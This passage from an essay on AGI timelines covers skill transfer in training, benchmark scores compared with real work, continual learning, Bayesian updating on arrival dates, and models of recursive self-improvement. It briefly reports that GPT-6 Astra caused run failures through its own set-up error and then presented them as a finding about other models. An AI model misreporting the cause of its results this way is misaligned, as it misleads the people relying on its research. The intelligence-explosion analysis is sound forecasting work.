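| Mathematics | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Conversation | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics raised the programming score by 24 points, although the training set contained almost no programming. It also helped with conversation, but less than half as much as training on conversation did. Surprisingly, training on conversation, with no correct answers supplied, improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did.

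When such different kinds of training produce the same improvement, they probably work partly by bringing out an ability the model already had from pre-training. The improvement is real, since Yin and colleagues found that the model made fewer reasoning errors and didn't just format its answers better. But the ability may be easy to bring out in mathematics and code only because pre-training includes so much of both.

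In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models on 3,000 examples from one subject at a time and tested them on all six. The models got better at mathematics, code and science, which are common in pre-training, even when they trained on other subjects. Logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and answering questions about tables are less common in pre-training, and the models improved meaningfully at these only when trained on them directly. The pattern was much the same in models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, so making the model larger did not remove the limit over that range. Models at leading companies are much larger, though, and may transfer better.

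Transfer between two subjects can be stronger in one direction than the other. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), models learned to pick the best of several candidate answers. Training on mathematics made them better at picking programs, but training on programs did little for mathematics. The paper attributes this partly to unreliable tests of programs, since a faulty program can pass a short list of checks. Variety in the training problems also helps transfer. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 generated problems from four kinds of coding environment did better on mathematics tests than one trained on 25,000 real problems from programming contests.

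Across these experiments, training carries over well to subjects that pre-training has covered and that have clear right answers, and much less well to others. If AGI arrived in 2028 and transfer still followed this pattern, task-by-task training would probably be much of the reason.

### Benchmark scores and real work

Another approach is to use factor analysis to find which abilities go together across AI models. The method searches many models' scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) for a few underlying quantities that would account for most of the differences. If a single general factor accounts for nearly all of them, models that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything, as broad transfer would predict. But weak transfer could produce the same pattern, because a company with more money can buy more training in every field, and its models will then do better in every field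 even if nothing carries over from one field to another.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. This overall score can hide differences between subjects, so Epoch also breaks it down by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable scored 167.

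A better test of transfer is work that companies have not turned into a benchmark. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its own staff (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. They stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces if a person had submitted it.

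The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks requiring judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to respond that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures, which its own mistake had caused, as a key finding about the tested models' abilities. Its skill at coding an experiment had apparently not transferred to recognising when the set-up might be at fault.

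Epoch repeated the test with newer models in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. If one general ability determined performance on everything, two models with the same index score should do about equally well on Epoch's test. The gap suggests that much of what raises a benchmark score does not carry over to ordinary office work.

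This is only one comparison, though, and the October round had just 11 tasks, so large differences on two or three of them could produce a gap of this size. Anthropic may also have trained Fable on more work of this kind, in which case its lead would come from training coverage. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reversed the order, ranking GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks from 11 fields, including finance, law and chip design, despite its weakness in software engineering. If the ranking depends this much on the choice of tasks, a general factor explains at most part of the difference between the models.

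AI is nevertheless improving at work far from mathematics and code. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and graphic design, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. The best AI completed 2.5% of projects acceptably when the test came out and 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The rise could come from transfer, from new training environments for design work, or from the software around the models, which also improved over that period.

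### What late arrival would say

If AGI still hasn't arrived by 2050, weak transfer would be an obvious explanation, though AGI could also arrive late when transfer is strong. With weak transfer, developers would have spent decades building training for one field after another, and progress would have been slowest in fields with little data.

One possible reason is that an AI might be able to do every step of every job and still make too many mistakes to do the whole job. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will complete a task of 100 steps without error only 37% of the time. Raising that to 90% requires a success rate of 99.9% per step. Reaching that rate could take many years, even if everything the AI learned carried over perfectly to other tasks.

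Scarce data could also explain a late arrival, but that explanation partly depends on weak transfer. A shortage of recorded therapy sessions matters much less if an AI can learn most of what it needs from novels, textbooks and ordinary conversation. In Barnett's formula, a lack of task data matters most when the transfer gap is large. A general shortage of text for pre-training, however, could slow progress even if transfer were excellent.

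The pattern of failures would help show whether the problem is unreliability or weak transfer. Unreliable AI should make occasional mistakes in every field, including the ones it has trained on most, whereas weak transfer should concentrate failures in fields with little training. The weakness at open-ended work in Epoch's October test looks more like such a concentration, although open-ended work is also harder to score, so developers may have been unable to train AI on it well.

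AGI by definition has to do virtually all cognitive work, so its arrival date depends on the last few fields rather than the average one. AI might match experts in nine-tenths of occupations by 2032 and not manage the rest until 2050. Someone who knew only the later date would conclude that transfer was weak, even though it had been strong in most fields.

### Where gains in AI research would go

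If transfer is strong, an AI that can take over AI research will also be good at most other cognitive work, and changes that make it a better researcher will tend to make it a better lawyer and engineer too. An intelligence explosion would then raise ability in every field at about the same time.

If transfer is weak, companies could automate AI research well before most other work. They have good reason to focus their training on it, they own large amounts of relevant code, and many experiments produce a score that a computer can check. Patel points out that AI companies mainly care whether a new method works and don't need the deeper understanding that mathematicians want from a proof. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin while AI was still bad at most jobs.

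An intelligence explosion that starts in AI research might not stay confined to it for long. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, grants that GPT-6 is narrow, since it can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. He argues that even a narrow AI's discoveries about how to train AI are general. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating images. So an AI with weak transfer could discover a learning method that gives its successors strong transfer.

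Patel discusses Cindy Wu's objection that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that an AI can improve on without cheating. An AI that was excellent at raising a given score would still need somebody to decide what to score. Patel replies that the error in predicting unseen text already measures general progress. He adds that pre-training data has improved mainly through better filtering and artificially generated text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. This is a good answer for pre-training, but it is less convincing for reinforcement learning on something like therapy, where somebody has to know what a good session looks like.

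AI research also consists of different tasks, and skill at some may not carry over to others. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether recent models could invent a training method as good as a published human one they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. These early results cover only one method, but they suggest that being good at coding and at raising a known score is not yet enough to make an AI good at inventing new methods.

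If Patel is right, AI with weak transfer could take over AI research in 2027, discover much better learning methods, and produce AGI in 2029. The early date would then not show that AI's skills had transferred broadly all along. The order of events would help reveal the weak transfer, because AI would have been doing nearly all AI research for some time while still poor at most other work.

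## What arrival time would say about whether today's systems are early general intelligence

An AI that discovers the learning method behind AGI might itself be nothing like AGI. So the claim that today's systems are early general intelligence can mean three different things:

- Today's systems already are general intelligence, in a weak form.
- The methods that produced them will produce AGI once developers scale and refine them.
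- Today's systems will help build a different kind of system, and that system will be AGI.

Someone can believe the last of these without the other two. They might think language models will never learn the way people do, but still expect them to run the experiments that lead to something better. If AGI arrives in 2028, the date could fit equally well with present methods having been enough or with AI having helped find a replacement for them.

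The two explanations have different implications for an intelligence explosion. AI may have contributed little if developers reach AGI by making the same kind of model larger, but if AI supplied a method that people had failed to find, it has already solved at least one hard problem through recursive self-improvement.

### Whether today's systems are already general

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that people would come to see the language models of the day as the first AGI, much as they now see ENIAC, built in 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was weak by later standards but was recognisably the same kind of machine as its successors. On this view, a model can be general even if it is mediocre at much of what it does.

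Dwarkesh Patel reacted similarly to models that reason step by step. He described giving a coding model a vague request and getting a working application ten minutes later. The best short explanation he could find was "baby general intelligence" (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025).

Dan Hendrycks and co-authors tried to replace such impressions with a score in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). The paper defines AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult, a lower bar than doing virtually all cognitive work. It divides human cognition into ten abilities, following a standard theory in psychology, and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, released two and a half years later, scored a little under 60%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

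An average score is a poor guide to how far a model is from AGI, even if a rise that large within one family of models looks like steady progress towards it. A model with full marks on nine of ten abilities and zero on memory would score 90%, but it would still start each workday with no record of its clients, its colleagues or the previous day's mistakes.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gives a lower figure. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Khurram Javed argue that the world is so much more complex than any AI or simulator that an AI's picture of it will always be approximate, so the AI must keep correcting that picture as it operates. They have founded a company to build AI that does this, which gives them an interest in the conclusion,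 though they presumably founded it because they believed it.

The arrival date has little direct bearing on this dispute, which is partly about how to use the word "general". People will find it natural to call GPT-6 an early AGI if the first undoubted AGI is plainly a later version of it, but probably not if that AGI works on other principles. Either kind of AGI could arrive in 2030 or in 2050.

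### The case that present methods are enough

Whether the same methods will lead to AGI is a more factual question. The leading companies are betting that they will, as Patel describes in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. They train models on millions of tasks with checkable results, across thousands of simulated workplaces, hoping the models will learn general habits such as recovering from errors and working for weeks towards a loosely specified goal.

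Researchers once thought language posed several fundamental problems that would each need their own solution, but companies solved most of them by training larger models on more text. Supporters of the bet therefore expect the same approach to overcome today's supposed limits. They concede that training is wasteful, but note that a company trains a model once and then spreads the cost over billions of conversations.

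There is also some reason to discount the apparent successes. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) admits that if he had seen Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work, which it could not. He concluded that intelligence and ordinary jobs involved more than he had realised. He thought it was reasonable to make the criteria for AGI stricter in response, and expected to do so again by 2030.

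### Learning on the job

The main argument against present methods is that the models lack continual learning, the ability to learn from experience after training. Patel's example is his own podcast. By June 2025 he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and he rated them five out of ten. His human editors had started with faults too, but they noticed what listeners liked and improved. A model can improve within a session, after he has rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but it loses that improvement when the session ends.

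He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next student, who has never held the instrument. No notes would be good enough. He estimated that if progress stopped in mid-2025, AI would eliminate less than a quarter of white-collar employment, because it could do many parts of a job but wouldn't get better at the job with experience.

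In December 2025 Patel also cited as evidence that the companies were paying to train models to use web browsers, spreadsheets and presentation slides. A model that was about to learn on the job wouldn't need this training, and a model meant only to automate AI research wouldn't need a consultant's skill with slides. This is suggestive, but a company might reasonably teach common skills once instead of having a million copies learn them separately, and customers will pay for those skills now. Patel grants the point for common tools but thinks most jobs depend much more on knowledge specific to one employer.

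Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the original essay that the gap between how people and models learn is one of degree. People probably learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. Current models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but both weaknesses are shrinking. He added that poor learning on the job was not what held AI back on most useful tasks, since models often failed at programming tasks that take a person three hours, which leaves little time for such learning.

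Another reply is that a model may not need to change at all if its context, the text and other material it can consult while answering, can hold its whole working history. Employees often take six months to become useful, so perhaps a model could hold six months of work in context. The obstacle is the amount of memory this would take. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, a model whose design is public, uses 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token, a word or piece of a word. In training, it retains only about 0.075 bits per token, roughly 35 million times less, since it has 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each and learned from 15 trillion tokens. An hour of video takes around a million tokens, so the model would need about 320 gigabytes to hold it in context.

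Engineers have found ways to compress this memory, and Patel doubts that the design of the models is the bottleneck. The harder part is getting what a model learns in a session back into its permanent parameters. One technique he discusses, on-policy self-distillation, uses two versions of a model. One has the full context of a long session. The other does not, and is trained to match the first one's predictions. It should then absorb what was learned in the session without memorising the transcript.

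More speculatively, the model could build a simulation of its workplace and practise there. Patel cites the AI EfficientZero as a precedent. After two hours each with an unfamiliar Atari game, EfficientZero can probably beat a human novice, because it plays dozens of simulated games for each step it takes in the real one. An office, however, is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

In June 2026 Patel thought some combination of these might give companies a form of continual learning by the end of 2027. If it did, it would be hard to decide whether present methods had been enough. Self-distillation is a new way of training the same kind of network, so observers could disagree about whether the result was a refinement or a new method.

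### Data efficiency

Continual learning is hard partly because a single job supplies little data. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, whereas leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, between 50,000 and a million times as many. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours.

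One objection is that evolution did the equivalent of a person's early training. Patel answers that the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store what a large model learns. Evolution may have supplied good learning rules, but people still must acquire their knowledge within a lifetime. Another objection is that people take in a great deal besides language through their eyes and ears, but people born blind or deaf develop the same general intelligence.

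A more promising objection is that larger models need less data, and the brain has perhaps 20 times as many connections as a leading model has parameters. Patel's answer uses the scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, which has the form

L = E + A / P^0.34 + B / D^0.28

Here L is the model's error in predicting text, P is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and E, A and B are constants. When a company divides its computing power optimally between size and data, the size term A / P^0.34 is about 0.8 times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so the data term could grow to about 1.8 times its old value without increasing the error. Because the exponent on D is 0.28, the model would then need less data by a factor of 1.8^(1/0.28), or a little over 8, which Patel rounds to 10. That would reduce a gap of 50,000 to several thousand.

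So making the same models bigger will almost certainly not make them as data-efficient as humans, but AGI may not require that. An AI can still be worth training if it has to read every public computer program to become a competent programmer, which is far more than a person needs. The inefficiency matters most where data is scarce and nobody can replay the situation. For example, nobody can rerun an election a thousand times to find out which speech won it, the way a company can have a thousand copies of a model attempt the same programming task.

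This leaves some doubt about whether present methods are enough to reach AGI. They could get there without learning as people do if enough human work can be practiced at large scale, or if skills learned on some tasks carry over to many others.

### What an early or late date would add

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person starts with a probability of 0.6 that present methods suffice for AGI. If they do, she thinks AGI will arrive by 2030 with probability 0.5 and by 2035 with probability 0.9. If they don't, her probabilities for those dates are 0.05 and 0.2.

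| When AGI arrives | Methods suffice, and AGI arrives then | Methods do not suffice, and AGI arrives then | Resulting probability that they suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 | 0.94 |
| After 2030, by 2035 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Not by 2035 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.16 |

If 2030 passes without AGI, she adds the last two rows, and her probability falls to 0.30 / 0.68, or 0.44. If AGI then came by 2035, it would rise to 0.80.

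An early date would be informative almost entirely because she gives AGI only a 0.05 chance of arriving by 2030 if present methods are inadequate. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that this chance should be much higher, treating AI methods as a family tree. Critics of language models such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus usually think the field went wrong with the transformer, which dates from 2017. LeCun still expects AGI to use deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which in its modern form dates from about 2010. So the replacement may be a fairly close relative of today's models.

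The essay uses Lindy's law to guess when it might appear. This is the rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. In one version, the chance of still waiting after another s years is t / (t + s), which falls to 75% when s is a third of t. The transformer is nine years old, so this gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which is 16 years old, there is a 25% chance within a little over five years.

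With 0.25 in place of 0.05, AGI by 2030 would raise the probability that present methods suffice only from 0.6 to 0.75, and no AGI by 2030 would lower it only to 0.5. I think 0.25 is high, though, because an advance as important as the transformer might still not be the one AGI needs. The essay answers the worry that developing a new method takes years by arguing that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, and that the companies have already built the computers.

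AI could also help find the replacement. We can include this by splitting the 0.4 into two cases of 0.2 each. In the first, present methods lack something but AI built with them supplies it, and AGI arrives by 2030 with probability 0.5, the same as if present methods suffice. In the second, AI doesn't find the missing piece, and the probability stays at 0.05.

| Possibility | At the start | If AGI arrives by 2030 | If it does not |
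|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods suffice | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| AI helps find a different method | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

Early arrival nearly eliminates the last possibility. But the first is three times as likely as the second before the arrival date is known, and remains so whatever the date turns out to be. The date could change this ratio only if one route were expected to be quicker than the other.

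### A forecast that assumes no method

The example begins with opinions about language models. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what someone without such opinions should think about when AGI will arrive. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and received only a yearly report on how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet. He counted a system as AGI only if it cost no more than a person doing the same work.

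Davidson treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After n years of failure, the estimated chance of success in the next year is

1 / (N + n/v)

The first year's chance was 1/N, so a large N means AGI looked difficult from the start. The number v sets how firmly the person holds that first estimate, as if she had already seen v successes in Nv imaginary trials. After n real failures, the proportion of successes is v / (Nv + n), which is the same formula. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example in which the first estimate is 1/100. After 100 failures, it falls to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10.

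Laplace's rule, the oldest of this kind, sets N at 2 and v at 1. It implies that the founders of AI should have expected a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and 91% in their first ten. Davidson instead looked at how long other ambitious research programmes took; the median among 11 successful ones was 75 years. He settled on a central first-year chance of 1/300, with v at 1, but stressed that the historical comparisons are weak and that reasonable people could differ by a factor of three or more.

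By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for the next year was 1/364. By the end of 2026 it is 1/370, and if 2050 passes without AGI it will be 1/394. Another 24 years without AGI would thus lower the yearly chance by only about 6%. In the invented example, nine years without AGI cut the probability that present methods suffice from 0.6 to 0.16. These are different quantities, but they show that years without AGI are strong evidence against a theory on which AGI was likely to come soon, and very weak evidence against one on which it was unlikely in any single year.

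Calendar years may be the wrong unit for counting trials. Davidson also counted each 1% increase in total research effort as a trial, or each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system. Both have grown quickly, so a recent year contains many trials. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted research effort and 15% when he counted computation. His combined estimate was about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

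An early arrival would favour the versions that assigned it the highest probability. For someone who had thought the three versions equally likely to be right, AGI by 2036 would raise confidence in the one based on computation from a third to 56% (0.15 / 0.27). This would mildly support the view that computing power drives progress. It would fit the claim that present methods only need scaling, but also the possibility that more computing power lets researchers, or AI, test more new methods.

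Davidson left out all evidence about how close AI had come to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. After the advances of 2026, leaving that evidence out probably makes them too low.

### Patel's change of view

In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. That December he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He defined AGI as automating 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and thought it might take a decade or two. In November 2026 he wrote that AI would equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier that year he would have said this would take most of a decade.

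A co-writer of the scenario *AI 2027* replied to Patel's June 2025 essay, saying that their only serious disagreement was about continual learning. The co-writer expected AI to automate AI research first, after which an advance that seemed due in 2032 would arrive within months. Patel rejected this in December, arguing that people had failed to find the algorithm for AGI for most of a century. He found it "super implausible" that an AI would find it while lacking learning abilities that children have.

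Patel changed his mind mainly because of what AI achieved in mathematics. He agrees with Ord that AI has shown little sign of asking deep questions or founding new fields, but replies that it solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He now thinks AI research suits such systems even better than mathematics does, because much of it is persistently combining known ideas. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier from ideas already in circulation.

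Patel has not concluded that the original gap has closed. Eleven days later, answering critics, he said that the models' missing learning abilities limit their usefulness and that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He noted that GPT-6 can't be his video editor, the job he had used in 2025 to define learning at work. He also named how quickly people master an unfamiliar video game as a key difference between people and current AI. His new forecast assumes that automated research will make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and that the gap will close during that year. So he now believes that today's systems will help build AGI, but he still thinks they lack something important.

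Mathematics only partly answers his earlier objection. It shows that an AI without a child's ability to learn can solve problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. But a Millennium problem is stated exactly, and a proof is either right or wrong. Patel suggests ways to measure learning ability too, such as how quickly an AI masters a new game, or whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. An automated researcher could use these measures to recognise success, but they offer few clues about how to achieve it.

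Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, accepts much of the same evidence but expects less to follow from it. He agrees that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run AI across many chips. He writes that this will make experiments far easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature", and that good ideas will become scarcer relative to the labour of testing them. Owen and Bye's early test, in which AI fell far short of one human-invented training method, fits Lambert's view somewhat better than Patel's.

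If AGI arrives in 2029, Patel's forecast of the date will have been right, but the date alone won't show whether he was also right in his earlier belief that language models lacked something essential. To find out, we would have to look at how developers built the AGI, including whether it learns from a week of work in a way GPT-6 could not, and whether people or AI found the method that made this possible. If AI found it, the early date would be considerably stronger evidence for an intelligence explosion than if developers had only trained a larger version of GPT-6.

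## What must be true for self-improvement to run away

An AI that discovered the learning method behind AGI would have completed one of the many rounds of self-improvement that an intelligence explosion needs. Whether later rounds get faster depends on how quickly the AI workforce grows compared with how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

### One trip round the loop

Suppose a company's stock of chips stays the same, so all progress has to come from software. AI does the research on how to build AI, and it produces better algorithms that let the same chips run more copies of the AI or a more capable one. This speeds up research, so the next improvement may come sooner. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the next one also takes more work.

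So far AI does only part of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is speeding up its work by delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen once AI could do all of this research, which might happen before AGI. They expect research to speed up suddenly then, because training an AI takes far more computation than running a copy of it. In early 2025, the chips used to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards, and Eth and Davidson expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. The copies could do the work of far fewer experts, though. If an AI needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an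 expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

A large workforce makes research fast, but it doesn't guarantee that research keeps getting faster. Eth and Davidson illustrate this by measuring progress in papers. In their example, one AI writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows because each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, with only twice as many AIs to write them.

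Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. The two AIs finish them in a month and a half. If the work keeps growing by half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. If the work instead exactly doubled each time, every doubling would take two months.

### The condition on r

Which of these cases holds depends on r, the returns to software research. Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all research done so far, doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total research doubles software twice, making it four times as good. If r is 0.5, the total research has to grow fourfold to double software once.

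In symbols, if S is the level of software and E is cumulative effort, S is proportional to E^r. Doubling S therefore requires multiplying E by 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the last. But the AI workforce has also doubled, so it gets through the work twice as fast:

length of next doubling = length of last doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2 = length of last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

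Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the multiplier is then below 1, and slows if r is below 1. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and with r at 3, each takes 63% as long as the last. In the example with papers, r is about 0.6 when the work triples and about 1.7 when it grows by half.

Eth and Davidson chose this relationship partly because many other technologies follow a similar one. The cost of solar panels, for instance, has fallen by a fairly steady proportion each time cumulative production doubled. Eth and Davidson concede that most of the evidence is speculative or indirect, and that their analysis could be wrong if the formula is.

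The table shows what different multipliers mean in time if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doublings completed | Months elapsed, each 0.7 times the last | Months elapsed, all equal | Months elapsed, each 1.2 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | 24 | 26 |
| 3 | 26 | 36 | 44 |
| 4 | 30 | 48 | 64 |
| 5 | 33 | 60 | 89 |

Five doublings make software 32 times as efficient. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, which corresponds to r of about 2.1, all five take under three years. If each later one takes 1.2 times as long, which corresponds to r of about 0.8, they take almost seven and a half years.

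An r above 1 is not enough for an intelligence explosion, because progress might speed up too slowly. If r were 1.07, each doubling would take about 96% as long as the last. If the first doubling took 12 months, progress would take about 17 years, or about 30 doublings, to become four times as fast.

Even with r below 1, software could improve rapidly for a while if the loop starts fast. In Eth and Davidson's example, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in under a year. They compare this very roughly with the recent pace of all AI progress, including the gains from more chips. If the loop started faster, it could produce several years of progress in one year before slowing down.

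### Growth without a singularity

If doublings continued forever, each taking 0.7 times as long as the last, software would double infinitely many times by month 40. This is a mathematical singularity, and Ord calls such growth singular. He doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to reach infinity, since some limit would intervene first. But the equations economists use imply that any growth faster than exponential is singular, and he shows that this follows from the form of equation they chose.

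The standard equation is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is the level of software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

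dA/dt = k × A^(1+λ−β)

Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, whereas Eth and Davidson's r is λ/β in this notation. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise they can differ widely. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.2, Ord's r is 1.4 and Eth and Davidson's is 3. Elsewhere, r has Eth and Davidson's meaning. Duplicated work also makes doubling times change more gradually, since each doubling takes 2^(λ × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. In this example, that multiplier is 0.76 instead of 0.63.

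Ord's alternative is dA/dt = A × log(A). This could happen if A measured the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of that number. Growth would then be doubly exponential, which eventually outpaces any ordinary exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time.

That equation is a fairly special case, but Ord has a more general reason to doubt singular growth. An AI can't benefit from a better successor until it has designed and trained that successor. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. Growth is singular only if generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period, and the gains from all those generations add up without limit.

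Larger gains on each trip cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. If the nth trip takes 1/n years, there is no singularity even if every trip multiplies A by 2^A, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., is infinite. If the nth trip instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and adding just 1/n to A on each trip is enough for a singularity.

A falling doubling time can therefore be misleading. Suppose each round of self-improvement takes six months, and AI improves by a factor of 4 in the first round, 16 in the second and 256 in the third. Its doubling time falls from three months to about three weeks. No singularity can occur while each round takes six months, even though a graph of doubling times would seem to point to one.

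Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate as AI took over research, settle into a much faster exponential once the loop could not get any shorter, and finally level off. He also warns that measurements over a limited period cannot prove or rule out singular growth, because later returns may differ. But an explosion does not require a singularity, since if AI made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

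### The time it takes to train a new model

Training is the most obvious limit on generation time, since companies spend months training their most powerful models. Eth and Davidson argue that a company can use some of its software gains to finish training sooner. If algorithms became 30 times more efficient, a company could train a model ten times larger in a third of the time. It could also improve its AI without a full training run, for example with better instructions and tools. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one.

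Training runs can't become arbitrarily short, but progress could still be very fast. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. If a company trained a new model every three months and each represented a tenfold gain, it would make four years of progress at the recent rate in one year. Their model of a software intelligence explosion gave broadly similar results when they included the need to retrain. It remains uncertain whether software alone could provide such large gains with each new model.

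### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet measure r for research done entirely by AI, but researchers can estimate it from human research by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. In a very rough example from Eth and Davidson, a typical algorithm for large datasets improved by 28% a year, while programming employment and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson put more weight on estimates by Epoch AI, especially the one for image recognition.

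| Area | Central estimate of r | Length of each doubling compared with the last, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 | 0.61 |

The image recognition estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4, so r could be above or below 1 even in the most relevant area. Eth and Davidson then adjust for gains these figures leave out, such as faster thinking and new abilities, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips, and the AI researchers in their scenario would not.

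Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and see about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate. They estimate that full automation would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. Software could then become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before reaching its limits, with r falling to zero as it approached them. From these assumptions, they estimate about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

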